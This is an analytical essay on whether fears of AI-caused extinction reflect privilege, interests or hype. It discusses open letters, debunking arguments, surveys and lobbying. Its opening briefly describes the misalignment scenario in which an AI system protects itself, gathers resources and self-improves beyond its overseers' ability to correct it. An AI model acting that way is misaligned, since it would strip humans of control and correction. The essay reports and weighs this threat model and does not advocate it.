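# The charge that talk of existential risk from AI is privileged worry and hype

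## What the critics claim, and what such a claim can show

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In practice the debate is mostly about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways it could happen. The first is through misuse or accident, where AI lowers the skill needed to make a biological or chemical weapon and someone makes one. The second, which takes up more of the literature, is through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system. Whatever its goal, the system will tend to protect itself and gather resources, because it can achieve nothing once it is switched off. If it can also improve its own intelligence,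 it might surpass the people trying to correct it.

Some critics attack that reasoning step by step. Since 2016, a number of scholars have instead argued that the fear of extinction reflects who holds it and what they gain from it.

The dispute has two loose camps. Those who treat extinction as a real possibility include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The other camp is made up of AI ethics scholars, who study the social effects of AI systems already in use. They include the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. They write about present harms such as wrongful arrest, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

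Neither camp has a fixed membership. In 2023 Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement, along with a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention.

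### From an op-ed to the open letters of 2023

The objection is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects, wrote in a 2016 op-ed that the worry about superintelligent machines belonged to affluent white men. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. A public quarrel followed in 2023. Hanna and Bender presented their side to a wide readership in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which Scientific American ran in print in February 2024. They made the same case in a book in 2025 and were still arguing it in 2026.

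The quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they would not. Daily Nous reported in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* that more than 1,100 people had signed by the following Tuesday night, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. The count later passed 31,000.

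The letter mixes near and distant dangers. Its questions to the reader start with propaganda and lost jobs and end with "loss of control of our civilization", and its demands include audits, legal liability and watermarks for synthetic media. The opening sentence refers to the profound risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and the first work cited in its supporting footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings plausible words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* pointed out that none of the paper's concerns centred on AI that is too powerful. Bender's own list of worries began with the concentration of power in a few hands,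 followed by the reproduction of oppression and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem.

The four replied on Friday 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their statement at length. Hype here means claims that exaggerate what a technology can do or soon will do. The four thought that such language lures people into trusting the output of systems like ChatGPT and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarises their view that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They also called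 the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter advanced "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute) and that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

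Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and that citing someone means claiming only that they endorse that particular sentence. The second answer is weak because the sentence contains the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which the four had singled out as hype. The institute had a better reply to the charge of neglect. In its published answers to questions about the letter, it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and other harms from AI systems "of any capacity".

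Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that day, counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bender responded the same day that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and the scaling up of biases. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had tried to prevent that reading. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence while dealing with those.

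### Three claims in one

Mitchell's remarks and Bender's tweet combine three distinct claims. The first is that people whose social position protects them from wrongful arrest and algorithmic wage cuts have the leisure to fear something remote. The second is that companies may gain when their products sound powerful enough to end the world, and that researchers and nonprofits may gain when donors believe the products are that powerful. The third, the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.

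Each claim requires different evidence. A survey of who worries about extinction can test the claim about position but not the claim about interests, since a company could profit from a fear that is most common among the poor. Testing the claim about interests requires looking at funding, marketing and lobbying. The distraction hypothesis calls for experiments on what people care about after reading about extinction, and for records of which issues legislatures and newspapers take up.

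The claims also differ in what would follow if they were true. Critics allege that position and interest cause the belief in existential risk, and that distraction is an effect of it. But a true belief can have bad effects. A hospital that spends its whole budget preparing for a pandemic may neglect its diabetic patients, even if it is right that a pandemic is coming. When Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion, the conclusion is only that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of AI today. One can accept that conclusion and still think that extinction is a serious possibility.

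Bender also makes a claim of a different kind. Writing about the pause letter, she said that no one has developed a "digital mind" and that the labs are not in the process of doing so. This claim is about machines, so only evidence about machines can settle it.

### What a belief's origin can show

The claims about position and interest are debunking explanations, which explain why people hold a belief without relying on the belief being true. Philosophers have found this pattern in disputes over religion, free will and mathematics, among other subjects. According to Korman's *Debunking arguments* (2019), the arguments in these disputes all move from a premise about what explains a belief to a negative conclusion about its standing.

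A well-developed example comes from moral philosophy. The philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection shaped our moral judgements according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be sheer coincidence if those judgements matched moral truths independent of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* offers a reply for those who believe in such truths. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can explain that it causes great suffering and violates its victims' rights. If those reasons are good and are why the person holds the belief, the evolutionary explanation has not replaced them.

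People who fear AI can give the same reply. A critic who shows that an engineer in San Francisco has motives for believing in the danger must also show that those motives, rather than the arguments the engineer would offer, explain the belief.

A critic who dismisses a claim because of the motives of the people making it risks committing the genetic fallacy. *Fallacies*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as discrediting or supporting a claim because of its origin "when such an appeal to origins is irrelevant". Two of its examples show the difference between relevant and irrelevant origins. In the first, someone says that a councilman's argument for a new convention center cannot be any good because he stands to gain from it. This is a fallacy, because the argument may be excellent. In the second, someone learns that the plan for a shopping center next to the Johnson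 estate came from Johnson, who is likely to profit, and asks the planning commission not to accept it without independent verification. This is reasonable, because the speaker treats the financial motive as a reason to check the plan rather than as proof that it is bad.

### Testimony and its discount

The origin of a claim matters most when we are taking someone's word for it. Most people have not read the technical literature on AI risk, but they know that Hinton is worried. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes one account on which listeners in this position make an implicit inference. They reason that the speaker, or people like the speaker, have generally been reliable about such things, so the speaker is probably reliable now and the claim is probably true. Evidence of bias weakens the premise about reliability, and with it the listener's reason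 to believe the claim.

The extinction statement of May 2023 is almost pure testimony. It consists of one sentence and a list of signatories, with no supporting argument, and the Center for AI Safety said its aim was to make known how many experts take the risk seriously. A debunker can therefore fairly challenge the statement, but how much would that challenge weaken it?

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, argues that a charge of bias is fair only if we have reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgements of this kind and that it applies to this person, and we know of nothing that counteracts it. A father who thinks his son won the school music contest can fairly be called biased, unless he is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. By this standard, we may discount the view of Sam Altman, whose company sells AI. It is harder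 to use a commercial motive against Alan Robock, a climate scientist who signed the same statement, or against Hinton, who left Google mainly to be free to criticise it, according to Swoboda and colleagues.

Ballantyne also rules out arguing that the fear is baseless, so clever people who share it must be biased, so their opinion counts for nothing. This argument assumes what it is supposed to establish, and anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent. Ruling it out protects the critics as well, since a scholar who has built a career on present harms also has a professional interest in which harms get priority.

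Selection is a separate reason for caution about lists of names. Ballantyne notes that a lawyer calls only the experts who help her side, and that a wise juror allows for this. Similarly, the people who sign an open letter are those who agreed with it, so we can't tell from the signatures how many declined.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader can discount an expert warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI seriously threatens human survival. A group of experts then says that it does, and the reader thinks they would be three times as likely to say so if the threat were real than if it were not. Suppose the two rates are 60% and 20%. In 1,000 such situations, the threat would be real in 50, and the experts would correctly warn of it in 30 of those. They would also give 190 false warnings in the other 950. The warning therefore raises the probability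 to 30 in 220, or about 14%.

Now the reader learns that these experts would have raised the alarm whether or not the threat was real, because of their social circle or their shareholdings. The alarm is then no longer evidence, so the probability returns to 5%. It does not fall to zero, because the experts' bias is not evidence against the threat. Partial bias has a smaller effect. If the alarm is still one and a half times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not, the probability settles at about 7%.

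A critic could push the figure below 5% only if the witnesses raise the alarm more often when there is no danger than when there is. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks them rare. Wishful thinking and a magic eight-ball are both unreliable, but the eight-ball still gets half its yes-or-no questions right. Klement applies the point to arguments that a belief is false because of the believer's class, race, gender or political motive. Such an argument fails unless people with that background or motive are very likely to be wrong about the matter, and showing that affluent engineers are worried does not establish that they are very likely to be wrong.

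Arguments and experiments need not be discounted because of who offers them, since others can check them. As Klement says, a valid argument with true premises is sound regardless of who puts it forward. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), argues that a claim's history is beside the point when there is independent evidence. Its example is that smoking is harmful even though Nazi Germany restricted it. The AI debate has independent evidence too. In 2022 researchers used a system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, a result that Swoboda and colleagues cite for the misuse route to catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author of their paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a good reason to check the paper's reasoning rather than take its verdicts on trust, but does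 not justify dismissing it.

However, checking a claim requires access to the evidence. Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American that nobody could test OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 solving problems outside its training data, because the company would not release or even describe those data. When outsiders cannot examine a result, they have to rely on the company's word, so what the company stands to gain becomes relevant again.

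## The claim that only the privileged worry about extinction

Crawford's June 2016 New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, begins with the attention that Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had drawn to the "singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans. Their warnings had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Crawford thought the worry was misplaced because sexism and racism were already getting into the algorithms that sort people at work, at home and in the courts. Her examples included photo-labelling software and ProPublica's study of the scores used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A Boing Boing post that quotes her central passage also lists hiring, policing and terrorist watchlists.

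In the central passage, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps, for them, the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already face marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here". She was suggesting that people with little to fear from a landlord, an employer or the police will fear only something powerful enough to threaten everybody. Her "perhaps" marked this account of their motives as conjecture, and she stated outright only that the people leading the discussion came from a particular background.

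Mitchell made a slightly different point when she told Reuters that ignoring active harms is a privilege. Her remark was about what the pause letter left out. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that some very important risks never get "Hollywood-level attention". She was not dismissing existential threats. She had argued in her research that the AI of the day could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, without coming near human-level intelligence.

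In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered another explanation, which traces the worry to an ideology they call "TESCREAL". The name is an acronym for a bundle of movements that includes longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Their explanation is also a debunking one, but while a fear produced by social position should be most common among the well-off, a fear produced by this ideology should be most common among people who have absorbed it, whatever they earn.

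The privilege claim is most plausible as a claim about what a narrow group of AI researchers might miss. They could be right about extinction and still overlook harms such as wrongful arrests, because nobody they know has suffered one. Defending the pause letter, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Reuters that it is sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. That is a good reason to take extinction into account, but it does not address the harms that the group might be overlooking.

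### What specialists worry about

If experts overlook harms they do not suffer, this should be evident when they rate a wide range of risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from several countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote, and could then revise their ratings.

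The 24 risks cover the whole range of harms from AI, including discrimination and loss of privacy, so the results do not measure belief in extinction. The top of the severity scale, "catastrophic", was also far short of extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, within five years, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms.

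Among the five most severe risks, the experts gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking or designing weapons. The other four were competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The centralisation of power is also on Bender's list, where it comes first. Even assuming that governments and companies take practical precautions, the experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe, one of them being inequality and unemployment.

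So these specialists were not preoccupied with AI as an apex predator. They also judged AI's users and the general public most vulnerable to harm, and developers and governments most responsible for preventing it. Crawford had made a similar complaint about communities with less power.

Discrimination did not reach the top five, however, and critics could reasonably blame the scale. Wrongful arrests happen to one person at a time, so they are hard to compare with a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on harms that are easy to quantify, such as financial losses. Anonymity protects dissenters from pressure to conform, but it doesn't help if nobody on the panel has the relevant experience.

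*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses a 2023 survey of AI researchers as a benchmark. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. This gap implies that a minority gave very high estimates. The argument about privilege is mostly about people with such estimates, and averages for the whole profession show little about who they are.

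### Who worries among the public

YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 American adults in June 2025 how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned, up from 37% in March. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the difference is probably due to wording, since it is easier to agree that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. The later poll also followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents.

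Answers to such questions are only rough evidence of what people believe. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. Many respondents have presumably not thought hard about either. Still, the crude version of the claim must be wrong, because affluent white men make up far less than 43% of American adults.

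A subtler version of the claim is that the privileged worry more than other people do. One result from the earlier YouGov poll fits this fairly well. In that poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But frequent AI use is a poor measure of wealth, and having worked in the technology industry is a better measure of closeness to Silicon Valley. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about any technology ending the human race, 43% of people who had worked in that industry were concerned, about the same as the 41% of all Americans who were.

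The political gap in concern about extinction has grown. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Liberals did not become much richer or whiter in three years, so social position is unlikely to explain the rise in their concern.

Figures by sex and income from two other polls seem at first to suggest the opposite of the privilege claim. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) found that 43% of women expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of men. Only 11% of women expect a positive effect, compared with 22% of men. A Fox News poll from April 2026 found that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared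 with 43% of voters overall.

But these questions are about AI in general, and a defender of Crawford could say the answers fit her view. She suggested that affluent men overlook the damage AI does now and fear only a superintelligence. Such a man might well tell a pollster that he has a favourable opinion of AI. To test her suggestion, we need a question about superintelligence, with the answers broken down by social position.

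*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. on the Clearer Thinking website, comes close to testing this claim. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). One was superintelligence, which the study defined as AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, possibly to humanity's harm. Half the participants also read a longer description, which warned that such a system could end all life on earth.

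Travis M. averaged each person's 16 ratings and looked for traits that predicted the average. Neither household income nor social class predicted it. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all the traits together explained only 8% of the variation. For the ratings of superintelligence alone, only spirituality had a correlation above the study's cut-off of 0.15, and it was weak, at 0.20.

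This is the most direct evidence against the privilege claim, but it has gaps. The cut-off would have excluded a weak link between income and fear of superintelligence, such as a correlation of 0.1. The online sample of 403 probably included few people as wealthy as those Crawford had in mind. The analysis also left out race, so the study didn't test the "white" part of "affluent white men".

This sample shared neither the priorities of the people who fear superintelligence most nor those of their critics. Misinformation was the top concern, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Bias and discrimination came tenth, inequality eleventh and superintelligence thirteenth, though the differences in the middle of the list are too small to mean much.

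Crawford's conjecture also assumes that people fear what threatens them personally, but this seems to be a poor guide to their worries about AI. In the same study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. YouGov (2026) found a similar gap that spring, with 46% of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively but only 28% expecting it to affect their own lives negatively. People regularly worry about harms they expect to fall on others, and an engineer who fears extinction and a professor who writes about wrongful arrests may both be doing so.

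### Harvard students and American voters

Two surveys allow a rough comparison between Harvard undergraduates, a highly privileged group, and American voters. Both asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, quoted word for word. Kestin and Soares report that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, whereas 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed in July 2023.

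If privilege produced the fear, we would expect the students to agree more than the voters, not less. The comparison is loose, though, because the Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed the students a year after YouGov polled the voters for the AI Policy Institute. The students were also much younger than the average voter. Youth does not obviously explain their lower agreement, since the Fox News poll found that voters under 30 saw more harm than help from AI in every area it covered. But that poll came two years later and was about AI in general.

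Nate Soares, one of the people reporting this comparison, has a stake in it as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His stake matters little here because other people collected both sets of answers. A more serious limitation is that, although Harvard students in general agreed at a lower rate, a few of them could still be very worried and go on to lead the debate.

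### Does knowledge produce the worry, or worry the knowledge?

People who defend the fear of extinction explain the disagreement differently, saying that the sceptics have not studied the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation on 111 people with experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

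Field asked participants how well they knew various ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system will tend to protect itself whatever its goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. Participants also rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

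Experts may become worried by learning the arguments, or those who are already worried may be more likely to study them, much as people who believe in God are more likely to read theology. Field's recruitment makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Field emailed 1,090 people. About one in ten replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. Most of those ten came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, to which Field also belonged. A fellowship in AI safety is likely to attract people who are already concerned about it.

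Critics can also cite the survey's finding that the most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning techniques. This doesn't necessarily mean that people who understand AI best fear it least. The same problem arises here, because engineers who think AI is dangerous may move into safety research and spend less time on those techniques.

A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two readings, but it helps to see how people who know little about the arguments react to them. Travis M.'s study included a small experiment that randomly assigned 200 people to read only one-sentence definitions of the 16 concerns and 203 to read the longer descriptions as well. The second group's average concern was 0.14 points higher on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be chance, so reading a few paragraphs does not seem to frighten people.

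A talk by a committed speaker may have more effect. In March 2026 Soares spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and from the audience. Kestin and Soares compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

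There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% of the 89 people endorsed the extinction statement before the talk. Their prior exposure to the arguments did not correlate significantly with how high they rated the risk beforehand, which is roughly what we would expect if they had come out of worry rather than knowledge.

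Both readings are probably partly true. The arguments can persuade newcomers, and the people who come to hear them are unusually open to persuasion. The second point gives Crawford's critique some support, because a field that recruits people who are already worried can become narrow without anyone intending it. Gebru and Torres can also point out that people may pick up an ideology along with the arguments. However, an ideology that circulates mainly among specialists cannot easily explain why 43% of the population is worried.

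### Who worries and who leads

Crawford's complaint was about the loudest voices, but most people who worry about extinction are not among them. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2%, or some 60 people in the sample, who thought extinction likely and did name it.

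Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Crawford made a similar point about people who already face bias, for whom immediate troubles come first. The few who put extinction ahead of almost everything else could therefore be as unrepresentative as she thought, and 60 respondents are too few to settle the question. Surveys of who worries also do not address her observation about who was leading the discussion in 2016.

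The public does not simply repeat what its most prominent spokesmen tell it, either. Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose people while 33% chose the agents. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had signed the extinction statement. At least 47% of Americans must therefore share the fear while distrusting the executives who helped to publicise it.

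## Criti-hype and the claim that doom talk sells AI

The claim that companies profit when their products sound dangerously powerful also begins with distrust of AI executives. Critics often call warnings of extinction "criti-hype", although Lee Vinsel coined the word with other targets in mind.

### What Vinsel meant

In his February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the central passage, which describes entrepreneurs and publicists who promise that AI, self-driving cars or genetic engineering will soon transform society. Vinsel says some critics accept the forecast and dispute only whether the change will be good. They add dangers to it, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

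Two of Vinsel's examples were *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media, and Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", her name for business built on harvesting personal data. He objected that both took the industry's boasts about its power over people at face value. An advertising company wants its clients to believe that its algorithms can change what people buy, so its claims are poor evidence that the algorithms can do so. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) applies the same criticism to disinformation researchers, arguing that recommendation algorithms have little ability to control what people buy or how they vote.

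In Pluralistic's *Criti-Hype* (2021), Cory Doctorow argued that criti-hype appeals to people inside the industry because a technologist who confesses to being an evil genius is still claiming to be a genius. His example was AI scientists who say they are about to cause mass unemployment, who seem to be admitting a sin but are also overpromising.

Vinsel was just as hard on academics. Since the 1990s, he wrote, university researchers had received large grants to study the ethics of one "emerging" technology after another, and many had repeated or exaggerated the most dramatic promises. He discussed ethics research on the human genome and nanotechnology, both of which did attract extravagant forecasts. Caulfield (2018) remarked in *Spinning the Genome* that, judging by the headlines, a "genetic revolution" had been under way for more than three decades. In *Nanotechnology was the AI of the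 2000s. What can we learn?*, wysr recalls trillion-dollar predictions and notes that the word has since dropped out of ordinary conversation, but does not conclude that nanotechnology failed. A technology can be useful even when predictions about its effects, hopeful or fearful, turn out to be wrong.

Vinsel took the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock. It means problems it would be nice to have, as opposed to actual present suffering. For example, an ethicist who worries about parents choosing their children's intelligence assumes that geneticists will be able to offer that choice. Vinsel thought this kind of criticism lends credibility to the industry's claims and distracts from problems that people already have.

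*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives an example of the first cost. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition software to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The paper classes such software as "Impossible AI", meaning it cannot do what its makers say. A law based on Merkley's fear would leave people unprotected in hiring and in most criminal investigations, and would support the makers' claim that the product works.

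Vinsel's targets included the AI Now Institute, a research centre that Kate Crawford co-founded. He faulted it for repeating a forecast about automation from the consulting firm McKinsey. Issues in Science and Technology's *Combatting Tech Hype* explains that such forecasts deserve suspicion because consultancies use "disruptive" technologies to get their sales teams access to clients. Vinsel's essay does not discuss extinction. He was criticising other critics of technology, some of them from the same camp that now uses his term against people who fear extinction. In 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that progressive academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest hyped invention instead of the things already hurting people.

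### How the word came to apply to doom

The idea came into wider use in 2023. Vice, in its introduction to a podcast interview with Vinsel, applied "criti-hype" to the fear of an artificial general intelligence that "fires all the nukes or turns us all into paperclips". Vice added that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

In her thread on the pause letter that March, Emily Bender was glad that the signatories were asking about propaganda and untruth. But she called the questions that followed, including those about nonhuman minds and loss of control of civilisation, hype that was "helping those building this stuff sell it". UMBAU's essay *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, from the same year, applied Vinsel's word "criti-hype" to the way the news media had repeated and inflamed the letter's claims.

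Alex Hanna and Bender extended the argument to regulation in an August 2023 article on Scientific American's website. That summer AI executives had met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to reduce "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender considered the commitments toothless and thought the wording hinted at an apocalypse instead of naming real harms. So a company might profit from fear both by impressing its customers and by steering regulators towards dangers whose regulation would cost it nothing today.

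They also described how people who fear extinction use company research. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4, and "AI doomers" then cited work of this kind as evidence that all-powerful machines might be coming. This is close to what Vinsel had described, since the alarm depends on accepting a seller's claims about its product.

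The jacket copy of Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, *The AI Con*, presents fears of an AI takeover as "symptoms of the hype" that corporations use to justify data theft and to devalue human creativity. In a thread on a Reuters story, Bender told journalists to be equally wary of hype-mongers of the "doomer OR booster variety". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

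That same month, Bender and Hanna (2026) used their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* to discuss a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University, said that Silicon Valley was selling the wholesale replacement of labour as great, terrifying and impossible to stop. All three regretted that a senator with a long record of defending workers had accepted this story. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing.

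### Whether fear pays

Doom talk is a sales technique only if its warnings make AI look powerful, that impression brings in money or favourable rules, and people give the warnings to get those gains.

A warning of extinction implies that AI has great power, or at least that some future system will. The wording can strengthen that impression. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms helps produce the misperceptions that hype depends on. The pause letter's phrase "digital minds" is one such description.

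It is harder to show that the impression benefits companies commercially. According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology, founders exaggerate because they need funds and nobody punishes them for it, but this explains inflated promises better than inflated dangers. Talk of danger can frighten off customers and lead to lawsuits. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender asserted the commercial benefit without measuring it. Measuring it would be difficult because companies tend to issue warnings while announcing more capable products, and investors may be responding to the products.

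The science writer John Horgan's version of the argument avoids this problem. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, he compares AI moguls to mobsters running a protection racket, who promise to protect us from a threat they create. But a protection racket works only if the mobsters can carry out the threat, so the danger could be real even if Horgan is right about the moguls' motives.

The companies have lobbied in different directions. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, asking the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had already signed a federal safety agreement or the European Union's code of practice. The next month Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned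 against the sponsor of a similar bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

OpenAI was asking for looser rules, which counts against the theory that executives use talk of doom to win strict rules that shut out smaller rivals. Anthropic fits the theory better, since it warns often and supports regulation. However, SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic, so the law is a poor barrier against small competitors. Hanna and Bender's suspicion that companies prefer vague promises to binding law has more support. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. But Trump favours rapid development because of competition with China, so the companies did not need a fear of extinction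 to get light regulation.

The warnings have also become a legal liability. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs cite the companies' admissions that AI might wipe out the human race, and complain that no other industry may treat the making of unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit does not show what executives expected to gain in 2023, since people can misjudge their interests. But a company that invented the danger as marketing would now have good reason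 to disown it, and Swenson notes that some chief executives have instead supported slowing development.

Even proof that talk of doom helps sell AI would not show that people in the industry engage in it for that reason. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to sell at the time. A critic can answer that this belief later helped him recruit staff and raise money, which is a fair reason to discount his testimony but not to think he made the belief up.

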